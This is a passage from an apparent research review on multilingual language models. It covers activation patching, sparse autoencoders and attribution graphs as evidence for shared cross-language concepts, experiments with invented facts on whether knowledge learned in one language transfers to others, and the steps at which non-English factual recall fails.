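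The researchers also had native speakers examine the errors by hand, and found that some of the apparent improvement was not better translation. The French "avocat" can mean either "lawyer" or "avocado". The model normally translated it as "avocado", but with averaged activations it wrote "attorney", which the test counted as correct. The other languages have different words for the two meanings, so averaging removed the ambiguity. Patching also stopped the model from copying words that look the same in two languages. For example, the model normally left the French "tour" unchanged, but with patching it wrote "tower".

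Most of the remaining wrong answers were partly right, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor", and few were as unrelated as "sheep" for "aunt". The averaged activations therefore carried some of the meaning even when they didn't produce the expected word. Results were worse for rare words, some of which almost never came out correctly. The main experiments covered only nouns in one small model, so they don't show whether a model shares more complex content, such as facts or reasoning steps, in the same way.

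### Splitting activations into features

Patching copies everything in a set of activations at once, so it does not identify the part that matters. Single neurons are of little help either, because most respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. It is a small network that rewrites the activations h as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

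h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is called a feature, each number a is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. In training, the autoencoder learns to reproduce h as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers then label a feature, for example as "flowers", based on the texts that activate it most strongly. If the feature is active for "flower", "fleur" and "花", it may represent a concept shared across those languages.

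*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found 503 features shared between languages in Llama 3.2 1B. Features shared by at least nine of the 15 languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Suppressing the features shared by all 15 made the model worse at predicting text in every language by similar amounts.

An autoencoder never reproduces the activations perfectly, so the analysis misses whatever the autoencoder leaves out. The features also depend on how researchers trained the autoencoder, and their labels can be unreliable. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script activates a largely different set of language-related features, so a feature labelled as belonging to a language may partly reflect the script.

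A cross-layer transcoder extends this approach from activations to the computation between them. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP transforms the information at each token. The transcoder learns to imitate the MLPs of all layers using sparse features. Each feature takes the activations at one layer as input and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

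Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its points are the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs, and its lines show how strongly each feature directly affects another. Most graphs are too large to read, so researchers remove the weakest parts and group similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the imitation, it is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing the features in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

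### Opposites in English, French and Chinese

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language of the prompt and selected the word for "large" in that language.

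The researchers then changed each of the three components in turn:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question.
- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", also from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that detect the language of the prompt. The model gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

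These swaps are stronger evidence of sharing than the graphs, because features found in English worked in French and Chinese. But the synonym features had to be set to six times their strength in the original prompt, which is well outside the model's normal operation. The graphs also differed more than the summary suggests. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs.

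To see how common shared features are, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either, then compared this with the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Lim and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models moved towards separate regions for each language. Both results could hold if a larger model uses the same features for a concept but adds stronger signals of the language, although neither study tested this.

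Attribution graphs gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method takes the model's attention as given, so it cannot explain how attention selects which information to move. In the French example, this hid one of the most important steps, the one from the features for opposites to the features for "large".

### Changing the mixture of languages

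Claude's training text is fixed and unpublished, so the experiment on opposites cannot show why shared features develop. To study this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They set the share of English at 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% and divided the rest equally among the other four languages. For each mixture, they trained a 12-layer model with about 178 million parameters on web text and a 4-layer model with about 69 million on simple stories. They also trained a 12-layer model on equal amounts of the four non-English languages. All the models used the same vocabulary, built from equal amounts of text in the five languages.

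The researchers trained transcoders on these models and gave each feature a multilingual score, based on the languages of the texts that activated it. If p is the share of those texts in a given language, the score is:

H = −Σ p log p / log 5

A feature active only in German scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. The researchers averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often.

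In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. The pattern was similar for every share of English in the training data, and also appeared in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. In the model trained without English, the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. Attribution graphs for individual prompts, such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", also had multilingual groups of features in the middle layers. The features near the output mostly belonged to one language. When the researchers switched off one language's output features and switched on another's, the answer in the new language rose in the ranking, but usually needed further adjustments to reach first place.

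The model trained without English is the clearest evidence that a shared space does not need English or any other dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space an architectural property. However, the 4-layer models had similar scores in every layer, so the pattern seems to require some minimum size or depth. A high score also does not prove that a feature represents a concept, since a feature that responds to full stops would be active in all five languages and score close to 1. The graphs partly make up for this by showing features with recognisable meanings, but they cover only a few chosen sentences.

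The study also used its transcoders to examine why these models do worse outside English. That question involves later steps as much as shared concepts.

### English or neutral?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models trained mostly on English build their concepts around that language, even if shared concepts can form without it. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English before the French words, but the English equivalents of articles such as "le" did not. For Mandarin, which shares no spellings with English, the share of words with an English equivalent in earlier layers ranged from 41% in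 Aya-23-35B, trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, trained mainly on English.

Because the logit lens is biased towards words in the vocabulary, Schut and colleagues also tested steering. They computed the difference between a model's activations for sentences about a topic, such as animals, and for other sentences. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes pushes it towards the topic. Differences computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. Schut and colleagues reason that if the space were neutral, differences from all languages would work about equally well. But the models have seen far more English, so English sentences may give a cleaner measurement of the same neutral concept.

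The patching experiments support a language-neutral space over one built around English. In EuroLLM, Körner and colleagues compared averaged activations from other languages with activations from a task that copied English words. English made up half of the model's early training text, so if the space were built around English, the English activations should have had an advantage. They had one at first when the output was English, but when it was Chinese or Russian, they did no better than the average of other languages, and sometimes worse.

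Lindsey and colleagues take a position between the two, concluding that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses "genuinely multilingual features" but that English is the default output. The model's shared features for "large" have stronger direct connections to the English word than to the French or Chinese words, which depend more on additional language-specific features.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested whether a model's activations contribute the content of a particular sentence or something more general, such as the output language. They selected sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to English. They then copied the last token's activations from the successful run into the failing one. As a control, they also copied activations from a successful translation of a different sentence. The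 same effect from both would mean the activations contributed something general, whereas if only those for the right sentence helped, they contributed its content.

In Gemma-3-4B, activations from prompts that asked for English began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16, and it made no difference which sentence they came from. At layer 17, the two conditions separated. The right sentence improved the translation and the wrong one made it worse. A reading test with four possible answers gave the same result. Activations from the same question in a language where the model answered correctly raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while those from a different question left it near 25%. Languages other than English mostly took effect much later. Two other models had the same order:

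| Model | Layers | English default | Content | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The first two steps were less distinct in Llama, where the change to English built up over several layers. The evidence for the last column is also weaker, because the copied activations rarely changed the output when the languages were closely related, such as Norwegian and Swedish.

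These results explain why the logit lens finds English words in the middle layers of a model whose concepts may be shared. If the model already defaults to English by the layer where the concept appears, the logit lens shows the combination as an English word. On this view, both sides are partly right, and how far each is right depends on the model. The experiments do not rule out that the concepts themselves are also closer to English. That could matter for words without an exact English equivalent, which tests based on simple nouns and translation tend to leave out.

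### Similar features may not be interchangeable

A feature can be active in two languages and still do different things in each. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with five small models that solved school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The autoencoders described each token with 128 active features. The researchers counted the features that were active in both languages for the same problem, then replaced the strengths of these shared features in one language with their strengths in the other. If the features are interchangeable, this swap should barely change the model's next-token prediction.

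The share of active features common to different languages varied greatly between models of similar size. It was 87% to 96% in Gemma-3-4B, depending on the layer, but only 4% to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B. In two Qwen models, it rose from 11–16% in the earliest layers tested to more than half in the last.

The researchers also trained a second autoencoder for each layer, called GI-SAE, which was additionally trained to represent the same problem with similar features in every language. This made the languages more similar at nearly every layer, as measured by CKA, a score for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same items. GI-SAE caused less disruption per swapped feature than the ordinary autoencoder at all 25 layers tested in the Qwen models, at seven of 17 in Llama and at none of 16 in Gemma. Disruption did not fall at most of Llama's layers, even though Llama had the largest gains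 in similarity.

The language models were the same in both measurements. The extra similarity came from the autoencoder, so a high score can partly reflect the autoencoder rather than the model. Gemma's high overlap may also be weak evidence of shared mathematical concepts. In one check, replacing its features with those from a different problem was no more disruptive than replacing them with those from the same problem in another language. Across the five models, many of the most consistently shared features marked the end of a sentence or the move from reasoning to the answer.

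Failing to find a shared feature does not prove that none exists, either. Qian and Scherrer switched a model's output to English in 76% to 97% of cases, for the pairs they compared, by copying whole activations. When they used only the features that an autoencoder had linked to the languages, the share of English outputs stayed between 0% and 5%. The activations contained a signal that affected the output language, but the autoencoder had not captured it as a small set of features.

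### A second language changes concepts in the first

When a model shares concepts across languages, one language can also alter the concepts of another. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether a second language changes how a model represents English words. They trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages.

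Two separately trained models use different coordinates, so their activations cannot be compared directly. The researchers first rotated one model's activations to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then took 1,000 other English concepts and measured their positions along 50 contrasts. "Wedding dress", for example, has a position on the line from "red" to "white". The disagreement D on one contrast is the average difference in position:

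D = average over concepts of |position in model A − position in model B|

Models trained on the same language with different random starting values also disagree, so the researchers subtracted the average disagreement between such English-only models. The bilingual models still differed from the English-only ones in all 32 comparisons. In the strictest comparison, where both models were trained on the same amount of English from different documents, the median remaining difference was 0.18. The difference was close to zero in the representations of single tokens at the input and, on average, largest in the middle layers, where other studies find the most sharing between languages.

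The second language could move the same English concept in either direction. This fits poorly with the idea that models translate other languages into and out of a fixed English space, at least for models trained on equal amounts of both languages. It also makes "neutral" a misleading description of the shared concepts, since they depend on which languages the model learned. However, the models were very small, each bilingual condition had only one training run, and the study did not test whether the differences changed any answers.

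### From a shared concept to a shared error

Lindsey and colleagues deliberately created an error in a shared part of Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing the concept "small" with "hot". This one change, taken from an English prompt, made the model answer the wrong question in English, French and Chinese, each time with a suitable word in that language. A fault in a shared concept can therefore cause the same failure across languages.

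A failure that occurs in every language may not originate in a shared concept. If a model answers "Hinduism" to the question about Thailand in every language, the same feature for Thailand may be active each time. But that feature would probably also be active if the model answered correctly, so its presence doesn't show where the mistake originates. Most of the evidence for shared concepts comes from tasks that models perform well, and Bogdanov and Huang kept only problems that a model had solved in all six languages. How often wrong answers depend on shared features is still largely unknown.

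A failure in one language does not show that the model has a separate concept for that language. EuroLLM's error with "avocat" came from how it interpreted the ambiguous French word, since it could produce "attorney" when it received the concept from other languages.

Patching could narrow down the source of a particular error. A researcher could copy activations from the English run that produced "Hinduism" into a run that produced the right answer, perhaps in another language or with different wording. If the wrong answer appears only when the copied activations come from layer 17 or later, the error is present at that token by layer 17. Activations from an unrelated question would serve as a control, because any large disturbance can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The error may still have arisen earlier or at another token. Qian and Scherrer point out that patching shows what information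 is available at one position, not necessarily where the model computed it.

Finding the error in a shared concept also would not show which text caused it. If learning a second language can change how a model represents English concepts, a mistake that appears in every language may have come from training text in only one.

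## Does a fact learned in one language become available in the others?

A false claim in English training text can cause errors in every language only if what the model learns in English transfers to the others. To measure how often this happens, researchers teach a model facts in one language and ask it about them in another.

### Why researchers invent facts

A model that answers correctly in Arabic may have learned the fact from Arabic text, so its answer does not show that it learned the fact from English. Training corpora are too large to trace how often each fact appears in each language, so researchers usually estimate this by counting the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris". This count mixes English and French documents, because both names are spelled the same in the two languages, and it can include pages that mention both names without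 saying that Paris is the capital.

Testing a model on real facts can make transfer look much better than it is. In *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026) asked Llama 8B about the lives of 400 real people, and its accuracy was similar in every language (52.3% in English). They then used fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to teach it about invented people, all of them in English and half of them in the target language as well. The last column of the table shows its accuracy on the people it was taught about only in English.

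| Target language | Real people | Invented people |
|---|---|---|
| French | 50.5% | 46.8% |
| Italian | 52.8% | 46.1% |
| Polish | 49.7% | 27.9% |
| Chinese | 49.5% | 26.6% |
| Japanese | 47.8% | 14.9% |

The model scores less than three points lower in Japanese than in French on real people, but 32 points lower on invented ones. It therefore probably learned much of its Japanese information about real people from Japanese text. However, fine-tuning may store facts differently from pretraining.

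### How much is one exposure worth?

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch and mixed 2,048 invented facts into the training text, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short passages per language, in the style of advertisements, news items or forum replies. It also wrote five multiple-choice questions, which the researchers kept out of the training text. The invented names were respelled in each script, so their English and Arabic forms shared no tokens.

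The researchers divided the facts into 16 groups of 128. Each group appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in English and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in Arabic, with one group for each combination. Half of the training text was English and half was Arabic. They then fitted a linear regression to the model's accuracy on each fact in English:

accuracy = α + β₁ × (English exposures) + β₂ × (Arabic exposures) + error

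Here β₁ is the gain in accuracy from one English exposure and β₂ is the gain from one Arabic exposure. Their ratio gives the cross-lingual equivalence score, or CLeq:

CLeq = 100 × β₂ / β₁

A score of 100% means an Arabic exposure helps the model answer in English as much as an English exposure does, and 0% means the Arabic exposure doesn't help.

In a regression for a model with 360 million parameters, 1,000 exposures to a fact in English raise accuracy in English by 49 percentage points, while 1,000 exposures in Arabic raise it by 0.312 points. An Arabic exposure therefore has 0.64% of the effect of an English one, so it takes about 157 Arabic exposures to match one in English. Averaged over both directions, this ratio, called CLeq, was 0.9%. It was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for an English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters.

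The model did learn something useful from the Arabic text, though not the facts, because it predicted English text slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone. Two common ways of linking languages during training made little difference. Swapping some words for their translations gave a score of at most 2.2%, and training the model to represent matching passages similarly gave at most 2.5%.

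These scores are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, and each score comes from a single training run. The regression also assumes that each exposure adds the same amount, but accuracy rises quickly over the first few hundred exposures and levels off at around 1,000. When Gaber and colleagues fitted a curve instead, the English–Arabic score was 0.15% for the small model and 0.09% for the large one. The curve fits better, but they prefer the straight line because it isolates the value of a foreign exposure more clearly. Transfer is very weak by both methods, and only the straight line suggests that it improves with model size.

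### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in script, grammar and vocabulary. To isolate the effect of separate tokens, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English. They duplicated the 65,536-token vocabulary and wrote each document in one copy or the other. If "cat" is token 500 in the first copy, it is token 66,036 in the second. The model receives no explicit signal that the two tokens mean the same thing, but they occur in the same kinds of sentences.

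Even between these identical languages, the model did not share facts. CLeq was −2.6%, indistinguishable from zero, and −1.5% for a model with 7 billion parameters. Using the same documents in both copies didn't help (−0.1%). Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent transfer, even without any difference in grammar or culture.

The problem is visible in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. The two sets of embeddings had a similar overall structure, but the average cosine similarity between a token and its twin was only 0.012. The model had learned the relationships between English words twice without matching up the two copies.

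The researchers then forced part of each embedding to be the same for both twins:

| Share of each embedding tied | CLeq |
|---|---|
| 0% | −2.6% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 82.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% |
| 99% | 99.1% |

Most of the improvement came between 20% and 50%. When the twins started with identical embeddings that could change freely during training, the score was 78.6%, so ordinary training weakened the initial match. Sharing only the most frequent 2% of whole tokens, which make up half of the text, also worked well, with a score of 59.9%.

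An earlier experiment suggests that the even split between the two copies matters. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, also trained models on copies of English with no tokens in common. With equal amounts of each copy, the average similarity between matching embeddings was 0.02. When one copy made up 90% of the text, the similarity rose to 0.28, and the model predicted the rarer copy as well as a model trained only on that copy, with about twice as much of it.

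Takase and Honda's estimates suggest that real corpora are often closer to the 90% mixture than to the equal shares Gaber and colleagues used. Gaber and colleagues' results may therefore understate how much ordinary models transfer between languages. But Schäfer and colleagues did not test factual recall, and they could not establish that the imbalance itself improved transfer between English and French.

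### Writing Arabic with English tokens

If separate tokens block transfer, giving Arabic the tokens of English should help. Gaber and colleagues used "word-wise translation", which replaces each Arabic word with an English one from a large dictionary and keeps the Arabic word order and grammar. One converted sentence reads "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". If two Arabic words had the same translation, they added a number to one, as in "dog1", so that a program could always recover the original Arabic.

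| Text paired with English (360 million parameters) | CLeq |
|---|---|
| Arabic in its own script | 0.9% |
| Arabic with word-wise translation | 12.6% |
| Arabic with a shuffled dictionary | 3.0% |
| Arabic spelled in Latin letters | −0.3% |
| Russian in its own script | 1.9% |
| Russian with word-wise translation | 23.3% |

The shuffled dictionary and the Latin spelling also represented Arabic with English tokens, but those tokens did not match the Arabic words in meaning, and both methods helped little or not at all. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 5.9% to 12.5%. Russian improved more than Arabic. The Russian text came from ordinary web pages, while the Arabic text was machine-translated from English, so the result is also unlikely to depend on the quality of the Arabic text.

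Even so, 12.6% is only a partial improvement, so separate tokens are only part of the barrier between English and Arabic. Tying half of each embedding gave 82.7% for the copies of English but 1.7% for the converted Arabic. Swapping words between languages during training, which had failed for English and Arabic, reached 71.8% for the copies. A dictionary ignores context, and English and Arabic still differ in grammar and word order.

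The size of the repair also depends on the measure used. The gain of 11.7 points over ordinary Arabic is well outside the margin of error (95% interval 7.5 to 16.1), but the fitted curve puts the improved score at 0.49% instead of 12.6%. On that estimate, 1,000 exposures in one language are worth about five in the other. Even that few can noticeably raise accuracy, because the model learns most from its first few exposures to a fact.

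### When do models separate their languages?

Other experiments show that the training data can determine whether facts transfer, even when the tokenizer stays the same. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 2 million parameters on two artificial languages. Each language was a set of sentence templates made from random words. In one language, "Aaliyah Anderson hat Aust meet V from Wh Sheffield" meant that Aaliyah Anderson was born in Sheffield. The two languages shared no template words, but people, cities and years had the same tokens in both.

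The models learned thousands of facts about births and deaths. Between 0% and 30% of these facts appeared in both languages, and the rest in only one. When asked about a fact in the language they learned it in, but with a new template, the models were right more than 99% of the time. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data. Even 40% is far above chance, since there were 100 possible cities. One model recalled every year correctly across languages but not every city.

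To explain this range, the researchers measured whether a model represented the same fact similarly in both languages. Their language unification score is:

unification = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

The score for a fact is the average cosine similarity between the model's representations of it in different languages, divided by the average similarity between its representations when phrased differently in the same language. If these averages are 0.4 and 0.8, the score is 0.5. Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. An untrained model also scores about 1, because it does not yet distinguish between languages, so the researchers combined the score with accuracy within a language when choosing the best version of a model.

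In models with poor transfer, there was an early phase when sentences were grouped by language more than by meaning. Blum and colleagues trace this to two properties of the training data:

- **Informativeness** is how much knowing the language helps a model predict the answer. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model that recognises Spanish can make better guesses before it has learned any individual facts.
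- **Extractability** is how easily a model can tell which language it is reading. The Greek alphabet gives the language away immediately, while Italian and Spanish are harder to tell apart.

A model tends to learn simple, useful patterns first. If the language is easy to recognise and helps the model guess, the model learns to separate languages before it learns the facts, and then represents the same fact differently in each language.

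The researchers tested both properties by changing the data. To reduce informativeness, they added new facts until every city and year was equally common in both languages. For comparison, they added the same facts in whichever language already mentioned that city or year more often. The balanced data led to better transfer, even when no fact appeared in both languages.

To change extractability, the researchers used single letters as tokens and wrote either both languages in lower case or one in capitals. Transfer was better when both were in lower case, although the facts and the tokenizer were the same. This is stronger evidence than the correlation with the unification score, because parallel facts could raise both the score and the accuracy.

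### Following facts through a real training run

OLMo-7B is one of the few models whose training text and intermediate versions are both public. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested versions of it on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, over the course of training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, most of them English. Its accuracy in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely rose afterwards. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Greek levelled off early, while Spanish, French, Catalan and Turkish kept improving. Script seems to matter more here than whether a language is related to English, since Greek is related to it and Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet, is not.

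The researchers estimated how often each fact appeared by counting documents that contained both its subject and its answer. Across all languages, the logarithm of this count correlated with the probability of a correct answer at 0.93. They conclude that OLMo learned most facts through repetition in each language and a smaller number through transfer from English. The apparent transfers mostly involved named entities and questions with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or main religion.

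The correlation describes average accuracy, but frequency is much less useful for predicting individual answers. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In Arabic, this rule was correct for 83% of the facts. But the model got 987 of the 1,197 facts wrong, so always predicting a wrong answer would have been almost as accurate. Of the facts the model got right, 209 of 210 in Arabic and 238 of 239 in Korean were below their language's threshold.

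Transfer from English could explain these answers. None of the Arabic or Korean answers below the threshold had the same spelling as the English one, so shared spelling cannot be the reason. The model's representations of a question and its English version were also more similar when it answered the question correctly. But some of the answers may be guesses, since a model that has learned only that Thailand is in Southeast Asia has a good chance of answering Buddhism when asked about the country's religion.

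Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested transfer more directly by removing real facts from the training text. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on Persian, which has a different script. They then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, each with one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones.

| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
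|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Without sentences containing both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence mentioning the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

Removing sentences that contained both the subject and the answer was not enough to hide a fact, perhaps because the two also appear in neighbouring sentences. After the researchers removed every mention of the subject, the model could no longer learn the fact from Persian. It still answered correctly in Persian for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English, compared with 24.4% of those it didn't know. Before the Persian training, the figures were 27.5% and 24.1%, so easier questions alone are unlikely to explain the larger gap. The model could therefore use some of its English knowledge in Persian, but not most of it.

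Transfer depended on how common the subject was in English. Accuracy was close to that of the English-only model for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, and 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Accuracy also depended on how easy the answer was to guess. After removing every mention, it was 32.4% when the wrong answers were plausible and 42.4% when they were random.

### Do shared tokens explain the differences?

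Shared tokens explain only part of the pattern. The copies of English had no tokens in common, and no facts transferred between them. In OLMo, Latin-script languages benefited from English more widely than languages in other scripts. Blum and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.69 in four recent open models between how much vocabulary a language shares with English and how consistent its answers are with the English ones. That correlation alone doesn't show that shared tokens are the cause, because languages with the same script can be alike in other ways.

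Sharing the tokens of a fact does not guarantee that it transfers between languages. The names and cities in Blum and colleagues' models had the same tokens in both languages, yet accuracy across languages was sometimes only 40%. Lasik and colleagues kept the Polish spelling of names and cities in every language, and Llama 8B still recalled few of the facts in Japanese. Shared tokens are also not always necessary, since Oji and colleagues found some transfer between English and Persian, which use different scripts.

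A better explanation is that facts transfer when the model learns to match meanings across languages, which shared tokens help it do. A dominant language and facts stated in both languages may also help. Oji and colleagues' model learned English from 187 billion tokens before it was trained on any Persian, while Gaber and colleagues' models learned two languages at once in equal amounts. That could be why Oji's model transferred some facts and Gaber's transferred almost none, but no experiment here directly compared learning the languages in sequence with learning them together.

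Extractability fits this explanation, because a model can identify the language immediately from the separate tokens. Informativeness fits less well, because the two copies of English cover the same subjects, so knowing the copy doesn't help a model predict which city comes next. Knowing the copy does, however, narrow the next token to one half of the vocabulary. Blum and colleagues' two languages use the same token for the answer, which may be why even their worst models transferred some facts.

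### What larger models might do differently

The largest of the models trained from scratch on invented facts had 7 billion parameters and learned two languages, while today's leading models are much larger and learn dozens. Blum and colleagues saw little difference when they made their models ten times larger, but even the larger models were tiny.

The number of languages could matter more than size. When Schäfer and colleagues trained a model on ten equal copies of English, it predicted each copy as well as a model trained on about 1.7 times as much text from that copy alone. With two equal copies, the model predicted each one slightly worse than a model trained on that copy alone. A model with limited capacity may have to share more when it learns many languages, so experiments with two languages could underestimate transfer.

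Most of these tests also record only whether the final answer is right. A model may have access to a fact in the second language but fail at a later step of recall, and in frontier models much of the gap between languages may come from variation between responses.

The invented facts resemble false claims in that a model cannot detect that Cultramive does not exist. The near-zero scores therefore suggest that a false claim found only in English text would rarely affect these small models' answers in Arabic. Unlike the invented facts, though, a real misconception usually competes with correct statements. If the English text repeats a myth and the Arabic text corrects it, these experiments do not show which version the model will give in each language.

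## At which step does recall fail when only some languages give the right answer?

A model may have learned a fact and be able to state it in English, yet get it wrong in another language. In an example from *Lost in Multilinguality*, Llama 2 7B answers "Toronto" when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, although the logit lens shows "Ottawa" in its middle layers. To answer correctly, the model has to:

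1. recognise 加拿大 as the name of Canada,
2. represent the question in a form that it shares with other languages,
3. retrieve Ottawa, and
4. write the answer in Chinese, as 渥太华.

The paper estimated when these steps happen by comparing activations between languages for three kinds of question pairs. Some pairs were translations of the same question, some asked for the same kind of fact (the capitals of Canada and Spain), and some were unrelated (the capital of Canada and the official language of Spain). In Llama 2, activations for unrelated questions began to diverge at about layer 9 of 32, which suggests that the model was processing what kind of fact the question asked for. Activations for questions about the capitals of different countries diverged starting at layer 12, as the model began to extract the answer. Those for translations of the same question diverged starting at layer 28, when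 the model switched to the target language. The measurements cover only the last token of each prompt, so they do not show how the model processes the country's name earlier in the question.

### Recognising the entity

The model may fail to identify the entity, the person, place or thing that the question is about. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 12 open models, using 2,619 facts in 17 languages. Each model was asked to translate the subject of each fact (such as Canada) and the answer (such as Ottawa) between every pair of languages. The paper calls an entity aligned if the model can translate its name.

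Language pairs with better alignment also had higher consistency, measured on correct answers only. The correlation was above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for answers in every model. This could mean only that models do everything better in well-represented languages, so the researchers also looked at individual facts. They counted a fact as aligned if the model translated its subject or its answer correctly in at least one direction. The model recalled unaligned facts in both languages less than 10% of the time.

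However, such complete failures are rare in multilingual models. Gemma 3 12B failed to give the right answer in both languages in 36% of cases, but failed all four translations in less than 1%. By this lenient definition, failed alignment could therefore explain only about 1% of its failures. In OLMo 2 1B, which was trained mainly on English text, failed alignment could explain up to 46%.

If a model fails because it doesn't recognize an entity's name, supplying the English name should help. Liu and colleagues added it in brackets after the original name, as in "フランス (France)" in a Japanese question. Averaged over all languages, accuracy rose from 43% to 56% in OLMo 2 13B, from 71% to 76% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 73% to 76% in Gemma 3 12B. Replacing the original name with the English one helped slightly less. The gains were largest in languages with non-Latin scripts, as one would expect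 if unfamiliar names caused some of the errors.

But OLMo 2 1B, which had the most trouble translating names, improved only from 27% to 31%, so recognising the entity was not enough for it to recall the fact. Besides identifying the entity, an English name may also help with retrieval by making the model process the whole question more as it would an English one.

How a language is split into tokens can also make recognition harder. In the small models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, an Arabic word took 1.97 tokens on average and an English word 1.53, despite the balanced vocabulary. The Arabic for "the radar" became three fragments, "al-r", "ad" and "ar", none of which means anything alone. The first layers, up to layer 3, had to reassemble such words before the model could process their meaning. Tokens in languages with more fragmented words also had weaker connections to the features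 that led to the right answer.

### Reaching the shared concept

A model can recognise every word and still fail to build the representation it would build in English. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, looked for such failures in multiple-choice questions on reading comprehension and common sense. They compared questions a model answered correctly in both English and another language with those it answered correctly only in English.

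One measure of alignment was whether, for each question, the activations for a text and one of its possible answers were closer to those for the same text and answer in English than to those for a mismatched pair. In 30 of 33 comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, this and two similar measures showed better alignment for questions the model answered correctly, though only eight of the differences were statistically significant.

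The researchers then patched activations from the English run into the failed run. The model had answered 148 reading questions correctly in English but not in Italian, and patching the next-to-last token at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of them. Some of these corrections could have come from copying the answer's letter instead of the meaning of the question, so the researchers also patched in activations from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter as a control. For 41.2% of the Italian failures, only activations from the same question in English corrected the answer.

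In those cases, the later layers of the Italian run reached the right answer from the English representation, so a fault after layer 14 is unlikely. The fault may have begun well before layer 14, for example in a misreading of the Italian text. The experiment could not detect a failure to put the answer into words, because the model answered with the letters A to D in every language.

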